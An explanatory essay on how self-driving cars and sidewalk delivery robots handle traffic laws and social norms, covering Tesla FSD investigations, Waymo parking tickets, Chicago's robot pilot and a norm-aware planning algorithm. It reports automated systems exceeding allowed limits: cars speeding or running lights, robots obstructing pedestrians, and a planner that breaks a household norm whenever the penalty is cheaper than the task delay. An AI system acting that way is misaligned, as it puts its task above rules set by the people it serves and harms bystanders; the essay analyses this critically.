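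When Tesla's Mad Max mode appeared in October 2025, some drivers reported that it could exceed posted speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argues that since the cameras can read road signs, a car that speeds or ignores a stop sign must be breaking the law deliberately. This is fairly convincing for speeding, because Tesla gave the faster driving styles higher maximum speeds, but less so for stop signs, because a camera that reads most signs can still miss one.

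Version 15 can also slow down when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster driving style. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows down there. The feature would be of little use in a car that always kept to the speed limit. Slowing for a camera and speeding up afterwards is a common human custom, but it does nothing for safety on the rest of the road.

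In the same release, the software monitors drivers less strictly in the faster styles. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's position that the human is always driving, because a driver has less time to correct a mistake at higher speed. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that it was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

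### NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports concern red lights or lane changes into oncoming traffic. In six of the red-light cases, the car entered the intersection and crashed. In at least some of the red-light cases, the car apparently stopped first and then drove on. Several red-light cases happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

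Few of these violations follow any custom. Drivers do not commonly stop at a red light and then drive through it into cross traffic, so errors in perception or planning are a more likely cause than imitation of human drivers. Some complaints describe a failure to stop fully at a red light, which could come from either cause.

Because the human remains legally responsible, NHTSA is asking whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to supervise it. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include what the software detected, whether this conflicted with its map, what it planned and when it warned the driver. These details could show whether the car misread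 a light or read it correctly and drove through anyway. NHTSA also asked for the miles driven with FSD engaged, as a measure of exposure.

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by FSD appears to remain at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026) mentioned it in October without reporting an outcome. In March 2026 NHTSA moved a different FSD investigation, on driving in glare and dust, to the more advanced engineering analysis stage. Electrek listed the traffic-violation case separately at the time. In September, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Model 3 using Tesla's driver assistance had killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey. It is unclear whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

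Tesla's driverless taxis, which it calls Robotaxis, have no human driver to take responsibility. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. Three of the four come from social media videos submitted with the petition, so the evidence is thin. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) reports that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

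### Stopping where the passenger is

A driverless taxi often has a reason to park illegally. Passengers want to be picked up at the door, but on a busy street the space outside may be a bus stop or a lane of traffic. If the taxi stops there, it breaks a rule and may block others. If it drives on to a legal space, the passenger has to walk, perhaps with luggage or in the rain. Human taxi drivers often double-park for a minute, so custom and law differ here too.

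San Francisco has the most detailed figures. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) uses city records to report 8,309 tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008. The table compares these figures with those for 2024. Its last column shows tickets per vehicle, based on the approximate fleet size, with the 2026 count scaled up to a full year.

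| Period | Parking tickets | Waymo's fleet | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | over 300 (San Francisco) | about 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | over 800 (Bay Area) | about 5 |
| 2026, to 19 July | 4,131 | over 1,200 (Bay Area) | about 6 |

Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) links the increase in tickets to the growth of the fleet, but tickets per car also seem to have roughly tripled. The cars may be making more trips each, or parking officers may be watching them more closely. The fleet figures are too rough to support a firmer conclusion.

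Waymo told NewsNation that many of its 2024 tickets came during brief pick-ups or drop-offs, when its cars take "the safest action available". That is a fair defence when a car pulls into a loading zone to keep a passenger out of traffic. But according to Carscoops, 138 of the 589 tickets were for street-cleaning violations, and a car without a passenger could wait elsewhere.

In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations since 2024 were for tow-away zones. The Next Web thinks the whole fleet is repeating one navigational mistake, which a better map would fix. That may be right, but passengers might also be asking for pick-ups in those zones, and the planner might be giving their convenience too much weight. In that case, the fix would be a larger penalty in the planner for stopping there. Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* reports that Waymo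 has successfully disputed some citations, and adds that there is no driver to ask to move the car.

Fines alone give a designer little reason to avoid these stops. The San Francisco tickets averaged about $115. If one illegal stop in 500 led to a ticket, the expected fine would be 23 cents per stop, which is probably less than a passenger would pay to avoid a two-minute walk. A planner whose only penalty for illegal parking was the expected fine would park illegally whenever it was convenient. To prevent this, the designer has to penalize the harm to other people, such as a cyclist who must swerve into traffic, or add hard constraints that rule out certain places altogether. Bus stops and spaces for disabled drivers would be good candidates.

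A parking ticket may not interrupt a driverless taxi's work. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade in SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 someone filmed a Waymo car driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still on its windshield.

### Notices of noncompliance in California

Cities can send a parking fine to a car's owner, but police normally cite the driver for a moving violation such as running a red light. This left a gap in California's rules for cars without drivers, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Miami Herald. A state law, AB 1777, and new DMV regulations address the gap. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

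The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must correct. If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its operating permit, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A notice carries no fine, as the website Wheelfront points out, so Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* is misleading when it says that the notices mirror the consequences for human drivers. For a company with a large fleet, though, a threat to the permit matters far more than a fine of a few hundred dollars, if the DMV is willing to act on it.

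Designers therefore need to keep records good enough to explain within three days what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. Programming a violation also becomes risky, because a fleet that repeats the same offence could collect many notices, all resulting from one decision by the company.

Enforcement still depends on an officer seeing the violation and choosing to write it up. An officer who ignores people rolling through an empty intersection at 2 mph may ignore a driverless car doing the same, so custom can affect enforcement even though the written rule makes no exception for it. The notices don't apply to an ordinary Tesla with FSD engaged, because it has a human driver whom the police can ticket.

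### An "acceptably low risk" in the United Kingdom

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing traffic infractions is acceptably low, so the Act doesn't require perfect compliance. A car doesn't travel autonomously if a person monitors it in order to intervene immediately, so Tesla's FSD doesn't qualify in its supervised form.

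An occasional misread sign could fit within an acceptably low risk, but a programmed rolling stop probably could not, because the car would commit the infraction whenever the programmed conditions were met. The Act sets no number for "acceptably low", but a designer would need to estimate how often the car breaks each rule. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car fails at fewer than one stop sign in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The encounters should resemble those the car will meet on the road, including faded signs and signs behind branches.

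The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, and British courts already use nearly the same phrase to decide whether someone drove carelessly. A developer who trains a network on everyone's driving would therefore need to pick out the careful and competent drivers or correct what the network learned from the others. Even careful drivers sometimes go slightly over the speed limit, however, so meeting the safety standard would not by itself show that a car obeys the law.

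The Act makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an authorised car drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a problem, or suspend the authorisation. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

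## Delivery robots on city sidewalks

Sidewalks have very few written traffic rules. People on foot avoid one another by slowing down or turning a shoulder, usually without thinking about it. A delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries restaurant orders at about walking speed, has to fit in with these habits. Its task is to arrive while the food is hot, and the main social norm it has to follow is to give way to people.

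### How a robot moves among pedestrians

Many mobile robots plan their paths with a cost map, which divides the ground around the robot into small squares and gives each one a score. A hard constraint keeps the robot out of squares that contain a wall or a person. Squares near a person carry a penalty that shrinks with distance. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total of travel time and penalties. As with the hospital cart, the size of the penalty determines how much room the robot leaves when it passes someone.

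People move, so the planner also has to predict where they will be. A simple method assumes that people keep their current speed and direction, and adds a margin of error that grows with time. Suppose a walker half a metre wide comes down the middle of a 2.4-metre sidewalk, and the software allows for 0.2 metres of drift to either side per second. One second ahead, the walker could be anywhere in a strip 0.9 metres wide. That leaves 0.75 metres on each side, enough for a robot 0.6 metres wide. Four seconds ahead, the strip is 2.1 metres wide and leaves only 0.15 metres on each side. A robot that treats the whole strip as blocked finds no way through and stops. With one walker the path soon opens again, but on a busy street other walkers can keep it blocked.

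In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person would not solve this "freezing robot" problem. In a dense crowd there may be no gap even if every prediction is exact, and people get through because they make room for each other. Their planner therefore predicts the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together, including the small shift a walker is likely to make as the robot approaches. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015), Trautman and colleagues tested the approach in 488 runs through real crowds. A leading planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one.

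But a robot that relies on people to make room also gets in their way. Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident who started a petition against the robots, said that when he and his family met one, "we instinctively got out of its way", according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. A cooperative planner would predict that reflex and use it. When two pedestrians make room for each other, both benefit, but this family made room for a delivery to someone else.

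### A wheelchair on a narrow sidewalk

Some pedestrians cannot step aside for a robot. Suppose parked bicycles narrow a sidewalk to 1.4 metres for a stretch of 21 metres. A robot 0.6 metres wide is 6 metres into this stretch when it encounters a wheelchair user 10 metres ahead, who has come 5 metres in from the other end. Even if the robot presses against the wall, it leaves only 0.8 metres, and the wheelchair user needs about 0.9, so one of them has to back out. Both move forwards at 1 metre per second and backwards at half that speed.

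If the robot stops, the wheelchair user needs 10 seconds to reverse out of the narrow stretch. The robot then takes 15 seconds to drive to that end, and the wheelchair user takes another 5 to get back to the meeting point. If the robot backs out instead, it reaches the start of the narrow stretch after 12 seconds. The wheelchair user never has to slow down and has passed the robot after about 18 seconds. The robot then needs 6 more to return to the meeting point.

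| Robot's choice | Robot's delay | Wheelchair user's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 s | 30 s |
| Back out | 24 s | none |

A planner that minimizes only the robot's delay will make the robot stop. If the planner also includes the wheelchair user's delay, multiplied by a weight *w*, the total is 10 + 30*w* seconds for stopping and 24 seconds for backing out. The robot therefore backs out if *w* is more than 14/30, or about 0.47, which means a second of the wheelchair user's time counts at least about half as much as a second of the robot's.

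A simpler planner may never make this comparison. It stops the robot because a stationary robot can't run into anyone, then waits for the person to go around, as most pedestrians can. If the wheelchair user can't reverse, perhaps because of a slope or people behind, both stay there until someone intervenes.

In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a wide street near the University of Pittsburgh when she found a delivery robot standing on the curb ramp she needed. She wrote in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019) that she was afraid of being left in the road when the lights changed, so she drove her chair up the curb beside the ramp. The university suspended the robot trial. The robot had been waiting to cross, which is the cautious choice around cars, and a person without a wheelchair would hardly have noticed it there. A rule against stopping on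 curb ramps would have prevented this, and it is fairly easy to program if the robot's map shows the ramps.

### A pedestrian with a duty to yield

Many US states class delivery robots, which their laws call personal delivery devices, as pedestrians. This lets the robots use sidewalks and crosswalks, and drivers generally have to treat a robot in a crosswalk as they would a person. But the robots have to give way to human pedestrians. The Texas Transportation Code, for example, requires a device to yield the right of way to pedestrians and not to obstruct them unreasonably. In the wheelchair example, a robot that stopped would arguably have yielded, but it would probably still be an obstruction. A robot programmed only to yield can therefore still get in people's way.

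A robot also has duties towards traffic when it leaves the sidewalk. In December 2024, a Waymo taxi and a Serve Robotics robot collided at low speed at an intersection in West Hollywood, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics*. The robot had reportedly moved into the turning lane as the taxi approached. The robot's legal status as a pedestrian doesn't determine who was at fault, because pedestrians may not simply step out in front of a car either.

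### Field studies

For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues watched one of the first city pilots, also in Pittsburgh, and interviewed passers-by. They report that the robots distracted and obstructed adults, children and dogs, and that strangers helped stuck robots. People who knew little about the robots made up stories about what they were for. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) describes Chicagoans also freeing robots from the snow. This help is kind, but it also means that the public does some of the operators' work for free.

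Most encounters are much less dramatic. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) analysed video of delivery robots on ordinary streets. They found that people often barely react to a robot, and that it gets through because those around it make small adjustments for it. An operator's log would record such a trip as a success with no intervention. This fits Robertson's complaint quite well, although many of those who adjust probably don't mind.

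Studies like these show what happens in an encounter, but cities also need to know how often encounters occur. Gehrke and colleagues (2023) used video from the Northern Arizona University campus to measure how closely in time robots, pedestrians and cyclists crossed each other's paths. Campuses are an easier test than city streets because they tend to have wide paths and young, healthy users, and the robots have proven popular there, as Restaurant Business notes. Campus results may not hold for a crowded street with an older population. In 2022 a group of researchers concluded that the robots were not ready for permanent programmes and needed more pilot testing, Grocery Dive reported.

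### Chicago's pilot programme

In 2022, Chicago approved a pilot that lets companies with a permit run delivery robots on sidewalks and in crosswalks within set zones, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. The city's transport commissioner said the pilot would assess whether the robots could work safely and effectively "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". This standard is stricter than a duty to yield, because a robot that stops for everyone still inconveniences people who have to walk around it. It is also hard to check, because a pedestrian who steps aside leaves no record.

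Coco Robotics brought its robots to Chicago in late 2024, and Serve launched 50 in September 2025. By spring 2026 the two companies had about 100 in the city, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reports that a human always monitors each Coco robot, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves and humans step in when necessary. The city originally said the permits would last two years and could not be renewed, but a council committee approved a renewal for Coco in May 2025, The Daily Line reported. The programme ends in May 2027 unless the council votes to continue it.

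Chicago officials said in 2022 that they would look at complaints made through 311, the city's non-emergency line. But the city did not add a 311 category for the robots until December 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived, so complaints from the first year are probably a poor baseline.

### Two broken bus shelters

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood. Two days later a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter a few miles away. Neither crash injured anyone. The crashes looked almost the same on video, but the companies explained them differently.

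Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told reporters that three internal sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was difficult to see. He described the robot's design as "Swiss cheese", meaning that each layer of sensing detects what the others miss. If each of three sensors misses an obstacle once in 100 times, and the misses are independent, all three miss it once in a million times. But clean glass in dull light can defeat every sensor that depends on light. The misses are then not independent, and in the worst case the three sensors together are no better than one. To address this problem, Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, because sound doesn't pass through glass.

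The robot's failure to detect the glass explains why it didn't stop, but doesn't fully explain the crash. Popular Science describes a video in which the robot is almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veers towards it. The planner may have mistaken the inside of the shelter for open sidewalk and chosen a path across it.

In the Coco crash, a remote operator chose to get around one of the bus shelter's posts by driving through the shelter, according to Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations. Hansen said weather had made the glass hard to detect. Coco has since told its operators never to take a robot through a bus shelter, even if the way looks clear. The rule is sensible even for shelters without glass, because a shelter is for people waiting for a bus. The operator had therefore broken a social norm before the robot touched anything. As with the Waymo taxi on East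 Oltorf Street, having a human in the loop did not prevent the mistake.

IBTimes Singapore blames both crashes on gaps in the maps of American sidewalks, which are less complete than road maps. Neither company mentioned maps in its explanation, but Serve's fix does depend on location, because its robots now slow down near bus shelters. A robot that has a shelter's location can slow down there even when its sensors detect nothing.

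### How safe are the robots?

Hansen said Coco's robots had covered more than a million delivery miles without a similar crash. In Chicago, the two companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. If a handful means five, that is about one incident per 6,000 miles, so a fleet of 100 robots that each covered five miles a day would have one about every 12 days.

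The incident count depends on what the companies notice. One man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him. If operators judge injuries by how people look as they leave, they will miss some. The reports also include cases such as a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots found flipped over.

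Both companies send the city monthly reports. Robertson's petition asks Chicago to pause the programme until the city releases data on safety and accessibility, holds a public hearing on jobs and sets clear rules. Releasing the data seems a modest request for a pilot meant to find out whether the robots work. The most useful figures would be how often per mile a robot stopped within a metre or two of someone, how long it stood there and whether the person had to leave the sidewalk. The robots' cameras could supply much of this, but someone would have to review the footage, and more footage of pedestrians raises privacy problems.

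The same figures would help to judge Serve's latest software. In late 2026 the company introduced a model, trained on deliveries by its fleet of more than 2,000 robots, that uses cameras and lidar (laser ranging) to detect social cues and infer what people nearby intend to do. Serve says the model cut human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than 50 percent, according to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a translated Reuters report. The robots could be faster because they freeze less often, which would be good for everyone, since a stopped robot is an obstacle. But they could also be faster because they have learned that people move when a robot keeps coming. A count of how often pedestrians changed course would help distinguish between the two explanations, which can't be done from speed and interventions alone.

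Kashani argues more broadly that every robot trip replaces a car trip, and that cars are far more dangerous to pedestrians. This is a strong argument when a robot does replace a car, but some short deliveries would otherwise go by bicycle or on foot, and cheap delivery may lead people to order more. Replacing car trips also benefits people on the road, while the robots burden people on the sidewalk.

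### The ward survey and the decision ahead

In early 2026 Coco and Serve wanted their delivery robots to cover all of Chicago's 1st Ward, and its alderman, Daniel La Spata, asked residents for their views. He received more than 750 responses, and nearly 84 percent strongly disagreed with sharing the sidewalks with the robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*. La Spata refused the expansion, and Coco said it would stay within its existing area.

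People who dislike the robots were more likely to answer, so the true share of opponents in the ward is probably lower, but selection alone can't easily explain such a lopsided result. The petition had about 3,700 signatures shortly before the shelter crashes and around 4,400 by the summer, a small number in a city of 2.7 million. Some residents like the robots. "They stop for you, they move out of the way," said Carlotta Trevino, who lives where Serve operates, though she objected that they take somebody's job.

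By the summer of 2026 Chicago had also closed two small areas to the robots, MyJoyOnline reported. The fleet has since grown elsewhere, and in December Serve began deliveries in the South Side neighborhoods of Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, which together have more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). By the time the council decides about 2027, more Chicagoans will depend on the robots or have had to walk around them.

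### Glendale and other cities

In Glendale, California, the robots appeared before the city had rules for them. Ardy Kassakhian, now the mayor, said nobody had asked for permission to use the sidewalks, and councillors at first didn't know which company owned the robots. He had seen broken-down robots in the way and a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, which sounds like the freezing problem. The city halted the service in spring 2026, and Serve moved its robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles.

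Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that on 22 September the council adopted a one-year pilot for two operators with up to 30 robots each. Each company must first sign an agreement, which the city can cancel without cause with 30 days' notice. Councilmember Elen Asatryan voted in favour but wanted the companies to respond faster when a robot breaks down. Kassakhian and one colleague voted against. Asatryan's demand is a good one however well the robots navigate, because any fleet will have breakdowns and a broken-down robot can block a wheelchair until the company collects it.

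In 2017, San Francisco considered legislation against the robots, which Virginia had already approved (Fortune, 2017). San Francisco now limits them to less busy areas, which keeps them away from the crowds in which they freeze, but also from many restaurants. Toronto has kept them off all its sidewalks since 2021. An official in Santa Monica has reported few complaints, which is mildly encouraging, though most people who step around a robot won't report it to the city.

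### Complaints that better navigation cannot settle

Some of these problems occur because the robot fails to detect an obstacle, such as a pane of glass, or because its map lacks a feature, such as a curb ramp. Better sensors and maps should help. Other robots perceive the scene well enough but still act badly, for instance by stopping where someone needs to pass. The remedy for this is to change the penalties and constraints in the robot's planner.

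An onlooker can't always tell the two kinds of failure apart, as with Waymo's taxis in closed freeway lanes. In September 2022 a video showed a Serve robot rolling through a crime scene that police had taped off, and this could have been either kind.

Other complaints concern how the company runs its fleet. On 31 August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk because several had rerouted at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot's route may have been reasonable. Robots also gather outside popular restaurants to wait for orders, and a worker at one in Lincoln Park told ABC7 Chicago that they take up much of the sidewalk (*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*). A path planner can't fix this if the company sends more robots to a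 doorway than there is room for.

The hardest complaints would remain even if every robot drove perfectly. Couriers would still lose work. Two class-action lawsuits in Chicago accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric data, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026), and robots that watch people more closely in order to yield to them may make the privacy problem worse. Robertson's main objection is that his family had to make way on "the one strip reserved for walking". An operator can answer that the robot should have moved first, and better software might make it do so. But he also asks what a walk would be like with dozens of robots on the same street. A two-second delay from one robot is trivial, but thirty such delays would add up to a frustrating minute. It is up to a city council to decide how many robots a sidewalk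 should carry and whether a private company may use it for deliveries at all.

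## A planner that treats broken norms as costs

The cost map in a sidewalk robot assigns a penalty to coming close to people. In 2018, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh published a planner that extends this idea to norms of any kind, from staying out of a bedroom to stopping at a stop sign. They wanted the planner, named the Modular Normative Markov Decision Process, to let a robot weigh its task against a large and changing set of norms without needing an impossible amount of computation.

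### Planning when the outcome is uncertain

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of:

- states, which are the situations the robot can be in, such as "in the kitchen with the tea"
- the actions the robot can take
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state
- a reward for each step, which is a negative number if the step costs something
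- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future

"Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

Solving the model produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state. A policy is more useful than a fixed route because it specifies what the robot will do if something goes wrong on the way.

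Suppose a household robot has to carry tea from the kitchen to the balcony, and every second costs it 1 point. The way through the study takes 20 seconds. The robot can also drive to the hallway, which takes 10 seconds, and from there to the balcony, which takes another 20. But there is a one-in-five chance that toys block the hallway. In that case the robot can wait for someone to clear them and reach the balcony after 60 seconds, or turn back and go through the study, which takes 30. Turning back is quicker, so without any discount the expected score for trying the hallway first is:

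−10 − (0.8 × 20) − (0.2 × 30) = −32

Going straight through the study scores −20, so the robot does that.

This calculation works backwards, from the best choice in the hallway to the best choice in the kitchen. A standard method called value iteration does the same for larger models. It gives each state s a provisional value V(s), then keeps updating the values with this formula until they stop changing:

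V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is a possible next state, P is its probability, R is the reward for the step, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum.

### What the planner stores about a norm

Suppose the household doesn't want the robot to enter the study while someone in there is on a video call. The table shows how the planner would store this norm.

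| Part of the norm | In the example |
|---|---|
| Modality (obligation, prohibition or permission) | Prohibition |
| Context: the situation the norm is about | The robot is in the study |
| Activation condition | A call begins |
| Deactivation condition | The call ends |
| Sanction for breaking the norm | A penalty of 25 points |
| Authority that issued the norm | The householder |
| Priority, where 1 is the highest | 3 |

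A sanction can also restrict what the robot may do afterwards. A driver who commits a moving violation may have to pay a fine and may also lose their licence. *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019), a master's thesis that develops the planner further, gives the example of a reckless driver who goes to jail, which leads to a new branch of states with their own penalties. Such a restriction can reduce the robot's total reward far more than a fine does, because it also takes away future rewards.

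The planner uses the penalty and the priority for different kinds of conflict. If a norm conflicts with the task, the planner adds the penalty to the task reward:

Rᵢ(s, a, s′) = R₀(s, a, s′) + Bᵢ(s, a, s′, Nᵢ)

R₀ is the reward for the task alone, Nᵢ is the set of active norms, and Bᵢ is the penalty for breaking them, which is zero or negative. By default the two terms count equally, but a designer could weight them differently. With a penalty of 25 points, going straight through the study scores −45 instead of −20, so the robot heads for the hallway.

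If two norms conflict, the planner keeps the one with the higher priority and ignores the other and its penalty. This is simple, but it doesn't push the robot to break the lower-priority norm as little as possible. If an ambulance's permission to speed overrides the speed limit, the ambulance would get no larger penalty for going 40 mph over the limit than for going 10 mph over.

### Why many norms overwhelm a single model

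Earlier researchers had put norms into Markov decision processes by making each norm part of the state. The state "in the kitchen" then becomes "in the kitchen, with a call in progress, the baby awake and the floor wet". If each norm is either active or inactive, every new norm doubles the number of states. A home with 50 locations and 10 norms has 50 × 2¹⁰ states, or 51,200. With 30 norms, it has about 54 billion.

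Krishnamoorthy and colleagues avoid this by solving many small models. One contains only the task. Others add a single norm, and the rest add a group of norms that can be active in the same state. Each model keeps the task's states and changes only the rewards. If no more than two of the 20 norms are ever active together, the robot needs at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 models, with 10,550 states in all.

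The method saves work only if most norms are never active together. This assumption seems reasonable for social norms, which Malle and colleagues found mostly apply in only one setting. The researchers concede that in the worst case, where every norm can interact with every other, their method ends up with the full model again. A busy intersection could come fairly close to the worst case, with rules on speed, lanes, signals, pedestrians and emergency vehicles all active at once.

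Small models also make it easier to change the rules. If the household adds a 21st norm, the robot has to solve at most 21 new models (one for the new norm alone and one for each pair it forms with an existing norm), and the 211 old ones stay as they are. With a single large model, the robot would have to solve the whole model again.

### How the robot picks an action, and how it gets stuck

The robot solves all its models in advance and stores the policies. Then, at each step, it does the following:

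1. It works out which norms are active in its present state.
2. If any of them conflict, it drops those with lower priority.
3. It looks up the stored policy for the norms that remain.
4. It takes the action that this policy gives for its present state, and starts again from step 1.

This is fast, but each policy accounts only for the norms in its own model. Suppose a norm against disturbing the cook is active in the kitchen, so the kitchen policy sends the robot out through the hallway. In the hallway, a norm against driving past a sleeping baby becomes active. The hallway policy includes no penalty for disturbing the cook, so it sends the robot back through the kitchen. The robot could go back and forth until the baby wakes up.

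The robot detects such a loop by checking whether it is repeating the same action in the same state. If so, it switches to a larger model that contains all the norms involved in the loop. That model's policy covers the whole stretch, so the robot leaves the loop and will not enter it again. The robot handles any loops that occur elsewhere in the same way.

The remedy assumes that the robot has already solved the larger model. But the algorithm as described combines only norms that apply together in at least one state, and the cook and the baby are in different rooms, so it would not combine the norms that involve them. The designer would have to add such combinations, which reduces the savings, or let the robot stop and calculate in the middle of its task.

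### The traffic example

The researchers demonstrated the planner in a simple traffic simulation with four parallel highways. The car's state is its position and the direction it faces, and it earns a reward only for reaching its goal. With norms for driving direction and speed, the car drives fast until it reaches the third highway, where it slows to obey the speed limit. When a stop sign is added, the car stops at the sign.

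In another run, a hospital emergency activates a permission to drive fast everywhere and ignore the stop sign. This permission has a higher priority than the ordinary rules, and the car heads for its goal as quickly as possible. According to the thesis, the car disregards all the other norms in this run. If those include the rules on driving direction, the car could drive into oncoming traffic at high speed, which few emergencies would justify.

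The run with only direction norms went less well. The car set off towards the second highway, then looped back and reached its goal by the third. The researchers explain that the model for the third highway did not include the direction norm on the second, so the car planned its route without considering a rule it was about to encounter. A taxi that did this would annoy its passenger and might have to turn round in traffic.

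### Fifty random trials

To measure the savings, the researchers generated planning problems with random transition probabilities and few rewards, varied the number of norms, and averaged the results over 50 trials. They solved the models both by value iteration and by a learning method called Trust Region Policy Optimization, to check that the results did not depend on the solver.

With the full model, computing time grew exponentially with the number of norms, and the researchers couldn't solve it for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 GB of memory. With the modular planner, time grew as the number of norms raised to a fixed power, equal to the largest number of norms that could interact. For example, if at most two norms can interact, doubling the number of norms multiplies the time by about four.

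The modular planner earned somewhat less reward than the full model, possibly because of loops. A third planner, which ignored the norms, did much worse as penalties accumulated. The reward combines task performance with penalties, so it does not show whether the modular planner earned less because it took longer routes or because it broke more norms, a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital.

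It is also unclear how well the modular planner does with 30 or 50 norms, when a robot would need it most, because there is no full solution to compare it with. Using random problems prevents the researchers from picking examples that suit their method, but many real norms cluster in the same places, such as school streets and hospital wards.

### When breaking a norm is the best plan

The main objection to this kind of planner is that it lets the robot break a norm, as the hospital cart did in the surgical corridor, whenever the penalty is smaller than the loss to the task from following the norm.

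This already happens in the tea example. With a penalty of 25, the robot heads for the hallway. If toys block the way, waiting adds 60 points, while turning back through the study adds 55 (30 for the time and 25 for the penalty). The robot therefore drives through the study during the video call. The table shows how its behaviour changes with the penalty.

| Penalty | Score through the study | Score for trying the hallway first | What the robot does |
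|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −32 | Goes through the study |
| 25 | −45 | −37 | Tries the hallway, and turns back through the study if toys block it |
| 31 | −51 | −38 | Tries the hallway, and waits if toys block it |

A penalty of 31 points keeps the robot out of the study only as long as the wait is 60 seconds. If it takes five minutes to clear the toys, the penalty has to be more than 270 points, although interrupting the call is no worse than before. The penalty therefore has to depend on the longest delay the robot might face as well as on how bad the violation is.

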